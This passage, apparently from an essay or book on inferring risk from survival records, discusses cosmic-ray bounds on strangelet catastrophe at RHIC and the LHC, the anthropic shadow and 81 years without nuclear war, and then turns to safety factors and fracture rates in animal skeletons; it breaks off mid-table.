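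That is still possible. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, played devil's advocate and found several more loopholes. For example, strangelets might break up at lower speeds than Dar and colleagues assumed, or turn into something harmless after absorbing hydrogen, the main ingredient of interstellar gas. He concluded that no bound follows from observation alone. The committee accepted that loopholes existed, but pointed out that a loophole removes a bound without making a catastrophe more likely.

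### What the Moon's survival rules out

Adrian Kent, a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, also questioned the statistics. The committee's bounds are the risks at which the expected number of dangerous strangelets on the Moon is one. In a 2015 addition to *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003), he noted that the Moon would still have had a 37% chance of surviving at those risks. Its survival is therefore not clear evidence against them. By the rule of three, 95% confidence requires an expected number of three, which makes every bound in the table three times weaker.

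A factor of three matters little when the bound is 1 in 50 billion. However, the first version of the committee's report put the bound for iron on iron at RHIC energy at 1 in 10,000 and called this "a comfortable margin of error". If RHIC had a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the Earth, the expected number of dangerous strangelets made by cosmic rays on the Moon would be one, and the Moon's survival would be unsurprising. Kent suggests the mistake came from the reassuring result for a different case, in which RHIC was almost certain to destroy the Earth. Cosmic rays would then have made about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and its chance of surviving would have been e^-10,000, which is practically zero. After Kent's criticism, the committee removed the phrase "comfortable margin of error". It also refined the calculation, which lowered the bound to the 1 in 100,000 in the table.

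Dar and colleagues made a similar mistake when they wrote that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. If the risk were equal to their bound, the Earth would have a 63% chance of being destroyed in that time.

The committee's bound of 2 × 10^-11 can naturally be read as the chance of catastrophe that an observer should assign to RHIC's 2 × 10^11 collisions after starting in ignorance and counting 10^22 harmless lunar collisions. The formula that Littlewood and Strigini applied to flight software gives this result. Someone who accepts the theoretical arguments against strangelets should put the risk much lower.

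### How small a risk is acceptable

Kent also objected that nobody had decided beforehand what risk would be acceptable. He multiplied the bounds by the world's population, which was then 6 billion. The bound from stellar explosions allows up to 120 expected deaths, and the lunar bound of 1 in 100,000 allows up to 60,000. He doubted that RHIC would have received permission to run if it had been certain to kill exactly 120 people.

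He also compared the bounds with British rules on nuclear waste, which aim to keep the yearly risk of an accident that might kill a handful of people below one in a million. Applying the same standard to everyone alive gives a limit of about 10^-15 a year, and counting future generations could lower it to 10^-22. The lunar bounds and Dar and colleagues' stellar bound are all far too weak to meet either limit. The committee also reworked the stellar argument for iron nuclei at AGS energy and got a bound of about 10^-21 over RHIC's lifetime. That would meet the first limit and roughly match the second, but only if iron at the lower energy is a fair model for gold at RHIC and strangelets last long enough to end up in stars.

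Álvaro de Rújula, one of the physicists behind the stellar argument, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. Others suggested accepting any risk smaller than the risk of extinction by an asteroid, which is roughly one in a billion a year. Kent replied that an unavoidable danger does not justify imposing an avoidable one on people who have not agreed to it. The better objection to his calculation is that RHIC had benefits. Kent accepted that these might justify taking a risk, but not calling it negligible.

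The multiplication is a fair test of whether a bound is reassuring by itself. It does not predict 120 deaths, because the true risk may be zero, and Kent says it is exactly zero if current theory is correct. He deliberately left the theoretical arguments out of his assessment, so his criticism refutes the claim that cosmic rays alone had shown RHIC to be safe enough, but it does not show that RHIC was dangerous.

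### What RHIC's own collisions added

RHIC ran for 25 years and produced more than 300 trillion collisions, including those between protons, before it made its last in February 2026, according to WSHU's *Brookhaven National Laboratory’s collider goes out with a bang* (2026). The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. When Johnson asked about the machine's upgrades, Brookhaven's physicists answered that heavy-ion collisions so far had caused "no issue". He objected that a strangelet might grow inside the Earth for years before anyone noticed. Dar and colleagues had allowed for growth lasting billions of years. The probability that anyone would have detected a failure that slow by now is still close to zero.

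RHIC's measurements were more useful than the fact that it had run without disaster. The European laboratory CERN was preparing the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which would collide lead nuclei at much higher energy. Dar and colleagues had warned that their stellar bound would be about 50,000 times weaker for the LHC, because cosmic rays of that energy are so rare. If iron could stand in for lead, however, the bound would become about 100 billion times stronger.

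Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, had new data to test both assumptions behind the lunar argument. RHIC had collided copper nuclei, which are close in size to iron nuclei. A model that treats the particles produced as coming from a source at about 1.6 trillion degrees fitted the mix from both copper and gold collisions, which made iron a more credible substitute for gold. The particles' speeds were also spread at least as widely as the committee had assumed, which supported its allowance for lunar strangelets slow enough to survive.

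The furnace model also provided a direct reason to expect no strangelets, since most would melt at a few tens of billions of degrees. Collisions at the LHC would be at least as hot as those at RHIC and have a lower density of protons and neutrons, leaving less material to form strangelets. Ellis and colleagues concluded that the LHC was less likely to make them than earlier machines. They planned to check the model with the LHC's first thousand or so heavy-ion collisions.

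These are good answers to two of Kent's doubts, though they rest on evidence from particles that RHIC produced, and an unknown particle could behave differently. Physicists also obtained the copper evidence only by running the machine whose safety was in question. Kent had suggested proceeding more cautiously, with further theoretical research and perhaps a series of tentative experiments before the full experiment.

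Public concern about the LHC centred on microscopic black holes, which theory predicts would evaporate at once. Ellis and colleagues calculated that cosmic rays striking the Earth had already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 complete LHC programmes of collisions, but any black holes made this way would also move fast. A stable, uncharged one could fly straight through the planet, whereas one made at the LHC might be slow enough to stay. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, therefore considered white dwarfs, the dense remains of stars like the Sun, which would stop even the fast black holes. Any black hole able to consume the Earth within the planet's natural lifetime would have destroyed white dwarfs much faster, yet astronomers see white dwarfs that are billions of years old.

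### The chance that the argument is wrong

A report that puts a risk at one in a billion gives the risk on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, wrote X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound, so that

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

Suppose the report's argument puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is seriously flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of one in a million. The total risk is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is wrong.

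A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in the stellar argument. If each had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%. Physicists have also made serious mistakes when lives were at stake. In 1954 an American nuclear test in the Pacific released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, because the designers had ignored a reaction in one form of lithium. RHIC had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that its safety case had ignored observer selection. Even Kent's paper overstated one of the committee's bounds by a factor of two. He corrected the error after Johnson failed to reproduce the number.

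The hardest quantity to estimate is P(X | not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, a 2017 work on the law of such experiments, correctly concludes that the ceiling on the LHC's risk is mostly the chance that its safety assessment is flawed, but the risk itself also depends on P(X | not A). In an example from Ord and colleagues, society accepts up to 1,000 expected deaths and the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. P(X | not A) would then have to be below 0.15% for the risk to be acceptable, and they thought it overly bold to assume this without a substantive argument.

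Such an argument seems to exist for strangelets. Most errors in counting cosmic rays would not make strange matter any easier to produce, and a catastrophe would still need all four of the committee's conditions. An error in the theory of quarks would be more worrying, because it could undermine both the theoretical case and the lunar calculation. Ord and colleagues agree that independent arguments reduce the problem, and they praised Giddings and Mangano for using several. Black holes should evaporate. If they do not, they should keep an electric charge that would stop them inside the Earth, where many produced by cosmic rays would already be trapped. If they lose that charge, the survival of white dwarfs limits how much damage they could do.

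Few failure-free records cover as much exposure as the Moon's. Even after the division by a million, it includes 50 billion times as many iron collisions as the gold collisions planned for RHIC. A fast conversion of the Moon would also have been impossible to miss. But another five billion years of survival would make the bounds only twice as strong, whereas accepting iron in place of gold makes them 100,000 times stronger. RHIC's copper collisions therefore strengthened the lunar argument more than waiting longer could.

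## Humanity's survival and the decades without nuclear war

Sandberg, in *Observer selection effects*, expects that the energy released by an imploding planet or moon would sterilise the solar system. If cosmic rays had turned the Moon into strange matter, then, nobody would be here to observe it. Anyone who looks back for a failure of this kind will find none, whether the danger was tiny or enormous, so it is not obvious that the absence of such failures is evidence of safety.

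### 200,000 years without extinction

*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used this fact to put an upper limit on the yearly risk of extinction from all natural causes, including those nobody has thought of. If the risk is a constant μ per year, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). At a risk of 1 in 100 million a year, humanity would almost certainly have survived 200,000 years. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would have been about one in ten, and at 1 in 14,000, about one in a million. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore consider a risk above 1 in 87,000 unlikely and one above 1 in 14,000 almost impossible. The rule of three gives a limit between the two, 1 in 67,000.

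The bounds become tighter if the record starts earlier:

| Start of the record | Years survived | Risk probably below | Risk almost certainly below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Similar fossil in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| First members of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

They apply only to risks that have stayed the same or fallen over that time, so they do not cover nuclear weapons.

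Snyder-Beattie and colleagues worried that the record might be misleading. If a species needs a long time to develop science, then any species that has science will have a long past, however dangerous its world. They therefore recalculated the bounds given that humans developed science before dying out. In their simplest model, science develops by chance at a constant rate. Even if this would take billions of years on average, the bounds less than double. If species typically died out within 1,000 years, the few that developed science would have done so unusually fast, in about 1,000 years, and would have a short past. Humanity's past of 200,000 years is therefore still evidence against such a high risk.

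The argument fails if science always takes a fixed time to develop, say 200,000 years. Every species that asks the question will then have survived that long, whether its risk was high or low, so its survival is not evidence of low risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find a fixed time implausible. With a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of lasting 200,000 years is e^-20, or about 1 in 500 million. Anyone who considers the possibility of such lucky survival should also consider that a species might develop science early, which hardly seems less likely. The timing of early culture varied a great deal. Some people in Africa were making art or advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, over 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

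"An Upper Bound for the Background Rate of Human Extinction" also checks its bounds against species whose extinction would not have stopped anyone from studying the question. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years, and a high estimate of the extinction rate for mammals is one per species every 560,000 years. There have been 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years. None of these figures suggests that humans have merely been lucky.

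### The anthropic shadow

Nine years earlier, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, had argued that the historical record makes the worst catastrophes look rarer than they are. Let P be the chance of a catastrophe in some period, such as a huge volcanic eruption, and Q the chance that humanity survives it. Imagine 1,000 planets with P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1. On 500 of them nothing happens. The other 500 have an eruption, and people survive on 50. Of the 550 planets that still have people, only 50, or 9%, have an eruption in their past. In general, survivors find a past catastrophe with probability

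PQ / (1 − P + PQ),

which here is 0.05/0.55, or about 0.09. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that the true probability is 5.5 times what the survivors would estimate. The factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero, so they wrote that people should have "no confidence" in estimates from history for events that would certainly kill everyone.

Ćirković and colleagues called the region of unobservable histories the anthropic shadow. For example, no planet with living observers can have a record of a recent hit by an asteroid 100 kilometres wide. This gap in the record affects hazards whose frequency scientists estimate mainly from traces on Earth, and they considered huge eruptions perhaps the best example. It is less serious for asteroids, because astronomers can now count those near the Earth directly. Ćirković and colleagues also rejected the argument that the survival of the Earth and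 Moon shows that particle colliders are safe.

### Why survival still counts

The 9% figure is correct, but it describes what survivors will find if P is known to be 0.5, whereas actual survivors know what they found and want to estimate P. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), Teruji Thomas, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that the shadow does not bias that estimate. According to him, long survival is evidence that potentially fatal events are rare. Among histories that end in survival, eruptions do occur less often than their true rate would predict. These two effects cancel, so the observed frequency is a good guide to the true one.

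Suppose there have been n periods with k eruptions, none of them fatal. The probability of that history is

[n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × P^k × (1 − P)^(n−k) × Q^k.

The last factor, Q^k, is the chance that humanity survived all k eruptions. It does not depend on P, so it drops out when the survivors compare possible values of P. The remaining factors give the probability of k heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability P, which is highest when P equals the observed frequency, k/n. Ćirković and colleagues derived the same expression for a series of disasters, so their mathematics supports using the observed frequency to estimate P.

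Suppose people find evidence of two eruptions in 22 periods and know that Q, the chance of surviving an eruption, is 0.1. They want to know whether P, the chance of an eruption in each period, is 1/11, the observed frequency, or 1/2. Surviving all 22 periods is about 79,000 times as probable if P is 1/11. Given survival, finding exactly two eruptions is about 15 times as probable if P is 1/2. Dividing 79,000 by 15 shows that the evidence as a whole favours 1/11 by about 5,000 to 1. Thomas thinks defenders of the anthropic shadow count the factor of 15 but ignore the factor of 79,000. He compares this to interpreting a medical test without considering how common the disease is.

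He also describes a man, Jacob, who tosses a coin many times while his dog watches. The dog sometimes barks when it sees heads, but this time it stays silent. Silence suggests that there were few heads, but Jacob has counted them, so the silence adds nothing to what he knows about the coin. Similarly, humanity's survival adds nothing to what someone who has counted past eruptions knows about how often they happen.

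If every eruption is fatal, survivors can only find zero eruptions. Thomas says they should still conclude that P is close to zero, just as they would for the probability of heads if a coin landed tails 1,000 times in a row. An estimate of exactly zero is probably too low, but that is true for any record without failures, and the rule of three allows for it.

The same reasoning makes Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' correction unnecessary. Their adjusted calculation takes as given that humans survived long enough to develop science, so it leaves out the evidence that this survival provides. Thomas includes that evidence and gets the original bounds, even if science always takes 200,000 years to develop.

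### Where the comparison with survivorship bias breaks

Toby Ord, one of Snyder-Beattie's co-authors, has described the shadow as a form of survivorship bias. Thomas tests this comparison with an example in which a man named David seeks out ten 100-year-olds who eat a Mediterranean diet. None has had a fatal heart attack, but this is almost no evidence for the diet, because David would probably have found ten such people even if the diet were bad for them. If he had instead picked ten people at random when they were young, and all had reached 100, that would be good evidence. The first study is weak because David chose people who had already survived. The impossibility of observing a fatal heart attack does not explain the weakness, because nobody he met at 100 could have had one in either case.

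The comparison therefore depends on whether humanity resembles the first group or the second. Thomas imagines Jill, who lives on a Mars where nothing threatens her species, and Jack, who lives on Earth. Jill would exist even if an eruption had killed everyone on Earth, so she can treat the survival of people there as evidence that fatal eruptions are rare. Jack knows everything about Earth that she knows. He differs only in knowing that he is Jack rather than Jill, which isn't evidence about how often volcanoes erupt, so he should reach the same conclusion.

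Jill's position does depend on her studying the Earth because it is a neighboring planet. If she had searched the galaxy for an inhabited planet and then been impressed by its safety record, she would be making David's mistake. A defender of the shadow can say that humans are in the same situation as someone who searched this way, because they could only have found themselves on a planet that survived.

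A version of Russian roulette shows why it is a mistake to ignore one's own survival as evidence. A player picks one of two identical-looking revolvers at random. One has a bullet in one of its six chambers, and the other has bullets in five. The player spins the cylinder, fires once and survives, as must be true of anyone able to consider the result afterwards. The player must then spin and fire again, but may change guns first. Keeping the same gun gives a 72% chance of surviving the second shot, compared with 28% for changing. Anyone who thinks that surviving the first shot is no evidence of which gun they picked should be indifferent between keeping it and changing.

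Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, likewise argues that such selection problems can arise for any kind of thing and that observers are not special.

### Other planets

Philosophers disagree about how people should reason from their own existence, and Thomas admits that he takes a side in his analysis. Under one of the two main principles, the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you had been picked at random from all the observers in your universe. Under the other, the self-indication assumption, you also give more weight to universes with more observers, since they offer more chances for you to exist.

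Jessica Taylor's post *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* applies both principles to the Cold War. In her example, a cold war has either a 10% or a 99% chance of causing extinction, and the two are equally likely at first. If humanity survives, as many people live after the cold war as before it. Under either principle, someone alive afterwards should favour the lower risk by 90 to 1, because the chance of survival was 90% under the lower risk and 1% under the higher.

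*Nuclear Fine-Tuning* objects that there may be many worlds. If so, some will avoid nuclear war even when the risk is high, and people in those worlds cannot infer from their survival that the risk was low. The argument comes from a debate about God, in which the existence of many universes would explain why one of them happens to suit life.

To test this, suppose we extend Taylor's example to a universe with a great many planets, all with the same risk. People living after a cold war make up about 1% of everyone who ever lives if the risk is 99%, and 47% if it is 10%. Under the self-sampling assumption, finding yourself among them favours the lower risk by 48 to 1, while the self-indication assumption still gives 90 to 1. Having many worlds therefore weakens the evidence under the self-sampling assumption but does not remove it.

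The decades without nuclear war are not evidence of a lower risk if you compare yourself only with people who live after their planet's cold war, since all of them survived. Philip Trammell, an economist at Stanford, worked out that to justify this comparison, you would need a principle on which you fix your place in time before asking which of the worlds that still have people you are in. He believes that nobody has argued for such a principle. He compares survival to a spell without rain, which should lower people's estimate of how often it rains.

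The choice of comparison group has long been a problem in this field. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, argue that this choice does not affect the substantive conclusions as long as the group is large enough for the question. They also treat a person's existence as part of the evidence. A group of only survivors seems too small for a question about the chance of surviving.

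Alexey Turchin and two anonymous co-authors defend the anthropic shadow. In reply to the self-indication argument, they say that all habitable planets may share some basic level of danger, just as life may be extremely unlikely to begin on any of them. This is possible, but it needs support from geology or physics, because survival is still evidence against it. They also suggest that a lucky planet may be fragile, like an overinflated balloon that has not yet burst. The Earth's climate, for instance, may be close to a tipping point that it has avoided by chance, and carbon emissions could push it over. That worry is reasonable even without an anthropic shadow, because if carbon dioxide is now rising as it never has before, the Earth's long survival happened under different conditions.

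### The date of the Earth's formation

In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) looked for an upper bound on the catastrophe rate that would hold even if the anthropic shadow is real. For some disasters, they could use evidence from other objects in space. The planets from Mercury to Neptune have not turned into black holes or strange matter in 4.6 billion years, and astronomers see stars more than 10 billion years old. This evidence does not work for vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would destroy everything it reached. Because it would spread at the speed of light, nobody could see it coming or see what it had already destroyed.

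Tegmark and Bostrom therefore used the date at which the Earth formed, 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If vacuum decay destroys any given region after τ years on average, the chance that the region lasts until time t is e^(−t/τ). Let f(t) be the rate at which habitable planets form at time t, which astronomers can estimate. The formation dates that observers find for their own planets are then distributed in proportion to

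f(t) × e^(−t/τ).

The more frequent the destruction, the more observers will find that their planet formed early. The unknown time that observers take to evolve does not affect this, because it reduces the chance of survival by the same factor for planets of every age. If the mean time to destruction, τ, were below 2.5 billion years, fewer than 5% of observers would live on a planet that formed as late as the Earth. If it were below 1.1 billion years, fewer than 0.1% would.

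They also calculated that if nature produces the dangerous collisions at least 1,000 times as often as particle accelerators do, the yearly risk from accelerators is below about one in a trillion.

Thomas objects that this method also ignores the evidence from the Earth's survival. Including this region's survival over the universe's 13.7 billion years raises the 95% limit on τ from 2.5 to about 4.5 billion years. The dispute over the shadow therefore changes the limit for vacuum decay by less than a factor of two.

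Tegmark and Bostrom say that their limits do not apply to dangers people create with new technology, such as nuclear war. The Earth's age and the survival of other planets are not evidence about those dangers.

### 81 years without nuclear war

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. By the rule of three, 81 years without nuclear war are compatible with a risk of up to 3.7% a year. The chance of a nuclear war in the next century would be about 98% at that rate and about 10% at 0.1% a year. The record does little to narrow this range, because 81 years without nuclear war are only about twice as probable at a yearly risk of 0.1% as at 1%.

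Sandberg used a uniform prior for the yearly risk of nuclear war and got an average estimate of 1.4% after 70 years without one. The same method now gives 1.2%. But under that prior, the average risk starts at 50% a year, which few people would have believed in 1945, so the result depends partly on the prior.

Conditions also changed over those decades. Until 1949 only the United States had nuclear weapons, and nine countries have them today. A calm decade with two rival nuclear powers is weak evidence about how a crisis among three would end.

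Observer selection matters less here than for vacuum decay, because most nuclear wars would leave survivors. Taylor reports Michael Vassar's argument that if nuclear wars were common and people usually rebuilt afterwards, a typical observer would live after the first one and find evidence of it, but nobody has found any.

Sandberg nevertheless thinks selection may make estimates of the risk too low. In his model, the world moves at random between levels of international tension, and the most dangerous level can lead to a war that leaves no observers. The surviving worlds have unusually calm histories, with more moves towards safety than expected from the true probabilities. This is a form of the earlier argument about eruptions, and Thomas's answer applies to it. The survivors know how often tension rose and fell, and they should also count their survival as evidence that war was unlikely.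 The chance that a serious crisis turns into war remains uncertain, because there have been few serious crises.

### Deterrence or luck

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz credited the peace to deterrence, arguing that nuclear retaliation would be so obviously ruinous that leaders who face it become cautious. The historian John Lewis Gaddis gave nuclear weapons part of the credit for what he called the "long peace", along with the simplicity of a rivalry between two superpowers and the satellites that let each watch the other. The great powers had fought two world wars in the 31 years before the peace began, which supports both accounts. Something made such wars less likely after 1945, but several things had changed at once.

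The political scientist Scott Sagan studied accidents and false alarms in the American nuclear forces and concluded that the organisations in charge were much less reliable than deterrence theory assumed. Benoît Pelopidas, who studies nuclear crises, argues that luck helped prevent nuclear war and that people who credit good management are too confident that they can control the weapons.

Two of the close calls that Sandberg lists illustrate the disagreement. During the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962, the commander of a Soviet submarine nearly launched a nuclear weapon with the political officer's support, but the second-in-command, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system gave a false alarm, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, avoided escalation by departing from standard procedure.

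These near misses are poor evidence of a safety margin, because nobody had measured how often an officer in Petrov's position would break the rules, or planned for Arkhipov to be on that submarine. This holds even if, as a defender of deterrence could argue, fear of nuclear war is what makes officers hesitate, and others would still have had to act on Petrov's warning before any missile was launched.

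President Kennedy put the chance of war in 1962 at between one in three and even. The peaceful outcome hardly refutes him, since by his estimate the chance of peace was between one half and two-thirds. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that if even 1 in 1,000 nuclear wars caused extinction, Kennedy's estimate would put the risk of extinction that year at more than four times their highest bound on the annual risk from natural causes.

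Sandberg's list also includes a training tape mistaken for an attack in 1979 and a Norwegian research rocket that set off a Russian alert in 1995. If these four incidents were independent and equally dangerous, then at 95% confidence, surviving all of them rules out only a chance of war above 53% per incident. If the chance was 20%, the world would have survived all four 41% of the time. With one such incident every 20 years, a 20% chance of war in each would mean a risk of 1% a year.

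Deterrence and luck may both help explain the absence of nuclear war, because they can protect against different causes of it. Deterrence gives leaders a reason not to attack on purpose. It does not prevent false alarms, and it can make them more dangerous if leaders believe they must retaliate before the missiles land. The 81-year record constrains estimates of the total risk from deliberate attacks and false alarms, but not of each one's share.

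Historians may still find more close calls in military archives. These would leave the upper limit of 3.7% a year unchanged, because more incidents without a war also reduce the upper limit on the danger of each one. But they would be evidence against the view that the risk was negligible, just as the burnt O-rings were evidence against the confidence of NASA's managers.

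## Animal bodies: what natural selection makes strong enough

Crises that could start a nuclear war are rare, but animals break bones in every generation. Natural selection has therefore shaped their skeletons through a very large number of trials, including failures. A gene that weakens the thigh bone passes into thousands of animals, which run, fall and fight in real conditions. If they die before breeding more often than animals without the gene, fewer copies of it reach the next generation.

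Natural selection can act on small differences. Suppose animals with one variant of a gene leave 1% more offspring than animals with another. Nobody watching them would notice, but the ratio of the first variant to the second grows by a factor of 1.01 each generation, and by a factor of about 21,000 over 1,000 generations. If the first variant began in one animal in 10,000, it would then be in two-thirds of them. Anyone who thinks an old and widespread trait is badly made has to explain why nothing better replaced it.

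Natural selection can act only on variants that have arisen, and all of them may fall short of what an engineer would require. Humans swallow food past the opening of the windpipe, so some choke. Nesse, Labov and Madhavan (2025), in *Explanations for failures in designed and evolved systems*, point out that separate passages might be safer, but that evolution can only modify existing structures. Selection also favours the traits that leave the most descendants, and these may not be the ones that fail least often.

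### More bone or more fractures

In a common textbook example, the cables of a passenger lift have a safety factor of 12, and those of a lift that carries only food have a much lower one. Hicks and Wang (2021), in *Safety factors as a 'design' principle of animal form and function*, credit the physiologist Samuel Meltzer with asking in 1906 whether animals have safety factors too. Several of his contemporaries thought not, because they believed that nature wastes neither material nor energy. Later measurements during strenuous activity showed that animals' long bones commonly have safety factors between 2 and 5.

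In 1981 the zoologist R. McNeill Alexander proposed a theory of how large these margins should be, which Alexander (1992), in *Optimization of Skeletal Structure in Vertebrates*, summarises. A stronger bone takes more material to grow and more energy to move. If a bone keeps its shape as it thickens, its strength in bending rises with the cube of its diameter and its weight with the square, so the cost of a bone with safety factor s is proportional to s^(2/3). Let P(s) be the chance that the bone breaks, and C the cost of a fracture, measured in units of the cost of a bone with a safety factor of one. Selection should then favour the safety factor that minimises

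s^(2/3) + C × P(s).

Alexander modelled the largest load an animal meets with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the load follows a bell curve. For example, about one animal in six could meet a load at least 1.5 times the typical maximum.

| Safety factor | Cost of bone | Chance of fracture | Cost of fractures | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 50% | 15.0 | 16.0 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 4.2% | 1.2 | 2.8 |
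| 2.7 | 1.9 | 0.65% | 0.2 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 0.03% | 0.0 | 2.5 |

Animals leave the most descendants with a safety factor of 2.7, at which about one in 150 breaks the bone. With a safety factor of 4, they would break it about 25 times less often but leave fewer descendants, because the extra bone would reduce their reproduction more than the prevented fractures would have. Under this theory, then, some animals break the bone even when the design is the best possible.

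The theory also predicts that a bone will disappear if its failure does the animal too little harm. It may explain the very thick leg bones of some moas, extinct flightless birds. Alexander supposed that no predators threatened them, so they had little need to run and heavy legs were only a small disadvantage. Large eagles did hunt moas, though, which weakens the explanation. Alexander also admitted that nobody could yet apply the theory quantitatively, because fractures cause deaths while bone requires energy, and nobody knows how to convert one into the other. The value of 30 in the example is arbitrary, and a value of 1,000 would give a best safety factor of about 4.2.

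### Broken bones and teeth

Animals do break their bones. Alexander reports healed fractures in about 0.5% of long bones in birds and 3% in some human populations. The true fracture rates must be higher, because an animal that dies of a fracture leaves no healed bone.

Theory predicts larger safety factors where conditions are less predictable. Lowell (1985), in *Selection for increased safety factors of biological structures as environmental unpredictability increases*, tested this on limpets, whose shells must withstand prying. Lowell divided average shell strength by the largest possible load and found that this ratio was higher where shell strength varied more. This supports the theory when the unpredictability is in the strength of the structure. In bird bones, the unpredictability seems to be mainly in the load. The left and right bones of a pair are so similar in strength that Alexander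 thought variation in strength could not be the main reason for their safety margin.

Teeth break much more often than bones. In *Tooth fracture frequency in gray wolves reflects prey availability*, Van Valkenburgh, Peterson and colleagues (2019) examined wolf skulls for teeth broken during life. The share of wolves with at least one broken tooth ranged from 33% in Scandinavia, where moose were plentiful, to 72% on Isle Royale in the United States, where moose were scarce. In Yellowstone National Park, it rose from 38% to 64% from one decade to the next, as the number of elk per wolf fell. Wolves with less prey probably eat more of the bones of each animal. The later Yellowstone wolves were also older, but age does not explain the whole rise, because the share of teeth that were broken also rose among wolves over six, from 3% to 10%.

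The wolves' teeth can hardly have evolved much in ten years, so the change came from the conditions in which the wolves used them. Most of the later Yellowstone wolves had still broken fewer than five of their 42 teeth. Selection acts on a wolf's survival and breeding, and a wolf can usually manage without one tooth. Wolf teeth would clearly be inadequate if the requirement were that none should break.

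Even a damaged leg may not be fatal. *Performance of wild animals with “broken” traits* (Hendry, Hendry and colleagues, 2022) reports that cameras along a forest trail in British Columbia recorded 12 limping moose, 1.4% of the moose sightings. Their speed and the timing of their journeys did not differ noticeably from those of uninjured moose. However, a moose too lame to walk the trail would not have passed a camera, so the study cannot show how often such injuries kill.

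### What the margin is for

A large safety factor may have little to do with safety. Most tendons carry at most about a tenth of the stress that would break them. Alexander and his colleagues attributed this margin to the need for stiffness. A thinner tendon stretches more, so the muscle has to shorten further to move the joint, which requires longer, heavier fibres. They calculated that muscle and tendon together weigh least when the tendon's cross-section is about 1/34 of the muscle's, and most of the tendons they measured were close to that. The same reasoning predicts the stresses commonly found in bones. Those stresses also correspond to a safety factor of about three, so Alexander could not tell whether selection on bones had favoured strength or stiffness.

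In a 1979 paper, "The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm", the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin objected to such explanations in general. They complained that biologists divided an animal into separate traits and assumed that selection had shaped each for some use. When one proposed use turned out to be wrong, biologists proposed another and hardly ever considered that the trait might have none. Arches that meet beneath a dome unavoidably leave tapering spaces between them, called spandrels. In St Mark's in Venice, mosaics fill these spaces so well that a visitor might think the builders had wanted them for the pictures. Traits may likewise be by-products of growth, remnants of an ancestor's body plan or results of chance.

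Geoffrey Parker and John Maynard Smith replied in 1990 that an optimality model assumes that animals are optimal rather than testing whether they are. It tests a particular guess about what selection favours and which options are open to the animal. If the prediction fails, the biologist learns that the guess was wrong.

Alexander's work on hollow bones shows how a bone's proportions can help identify what natural selection made it strong enough to do. The lightest marrow-filled bone that can survive a single overload or a blow has a radius 2.2 times its wall thickness. The best ratio is 3.0 for resisting fatigue and 4.0 for stiffness. In land mammals, the most common ratio is about 2, which favours the overload or blow explanation. But individual ratios ranged from 1.0 to 3.7, so a biologist with only one unusual bone could have explained almost any ratio by choosing an aim to fit it.

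The reply is a good defence of the method, but it concedes that if a model assumes a bone is optimal, a successful prediction cannot also be independent proof that the bone is as good as it could be. Finding the best version of a trait also does not show that the trait is worth having. *The Costs of Cellular Features* (2022), a textbook chapter, makes this distinction and says that biologists still commonly treat every feature of a cell as an adaptation.

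### Dangers too rare for selection

Suppose a danger kills a fraction q of the animals in each generation before they breed. A perfect defence raises survival from 1 − q to 1, a gain of about q. If the defence reduces the number of offspring by a larger fraction than that, selection removes it. Even a defence that doesn't reduce the number of offspring may disappear by chance, because some animals leave many descendants and others none for reasons unrelated to their genes.

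Chance matters most in small populations. Biologists measure its strength by the effective population size, N, which is the size of an idealised population with the same amount of random change. The evolutionary biologist Michael Lynch describes a "drift barrier", where selection cannot sustain further improvement because the advantage would be less than 1/(2N). For N = 10,000, this threshold is 1 in 20,000.

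The change at the barrier is gradual. According to a standard formula, if each copy of a new mutation gives an advantage s, the chance that the mutation eventually spreads to the whole population is

(1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−4Ns)).

A mutation that destroys an existing defence has a negative s. The table gives the results for N = 10,000.

| Advantage of the defence, per copy | Chance that a new defence spreads to all | Chance that a mutation destroying it spreads to all |
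|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500 | practically none |
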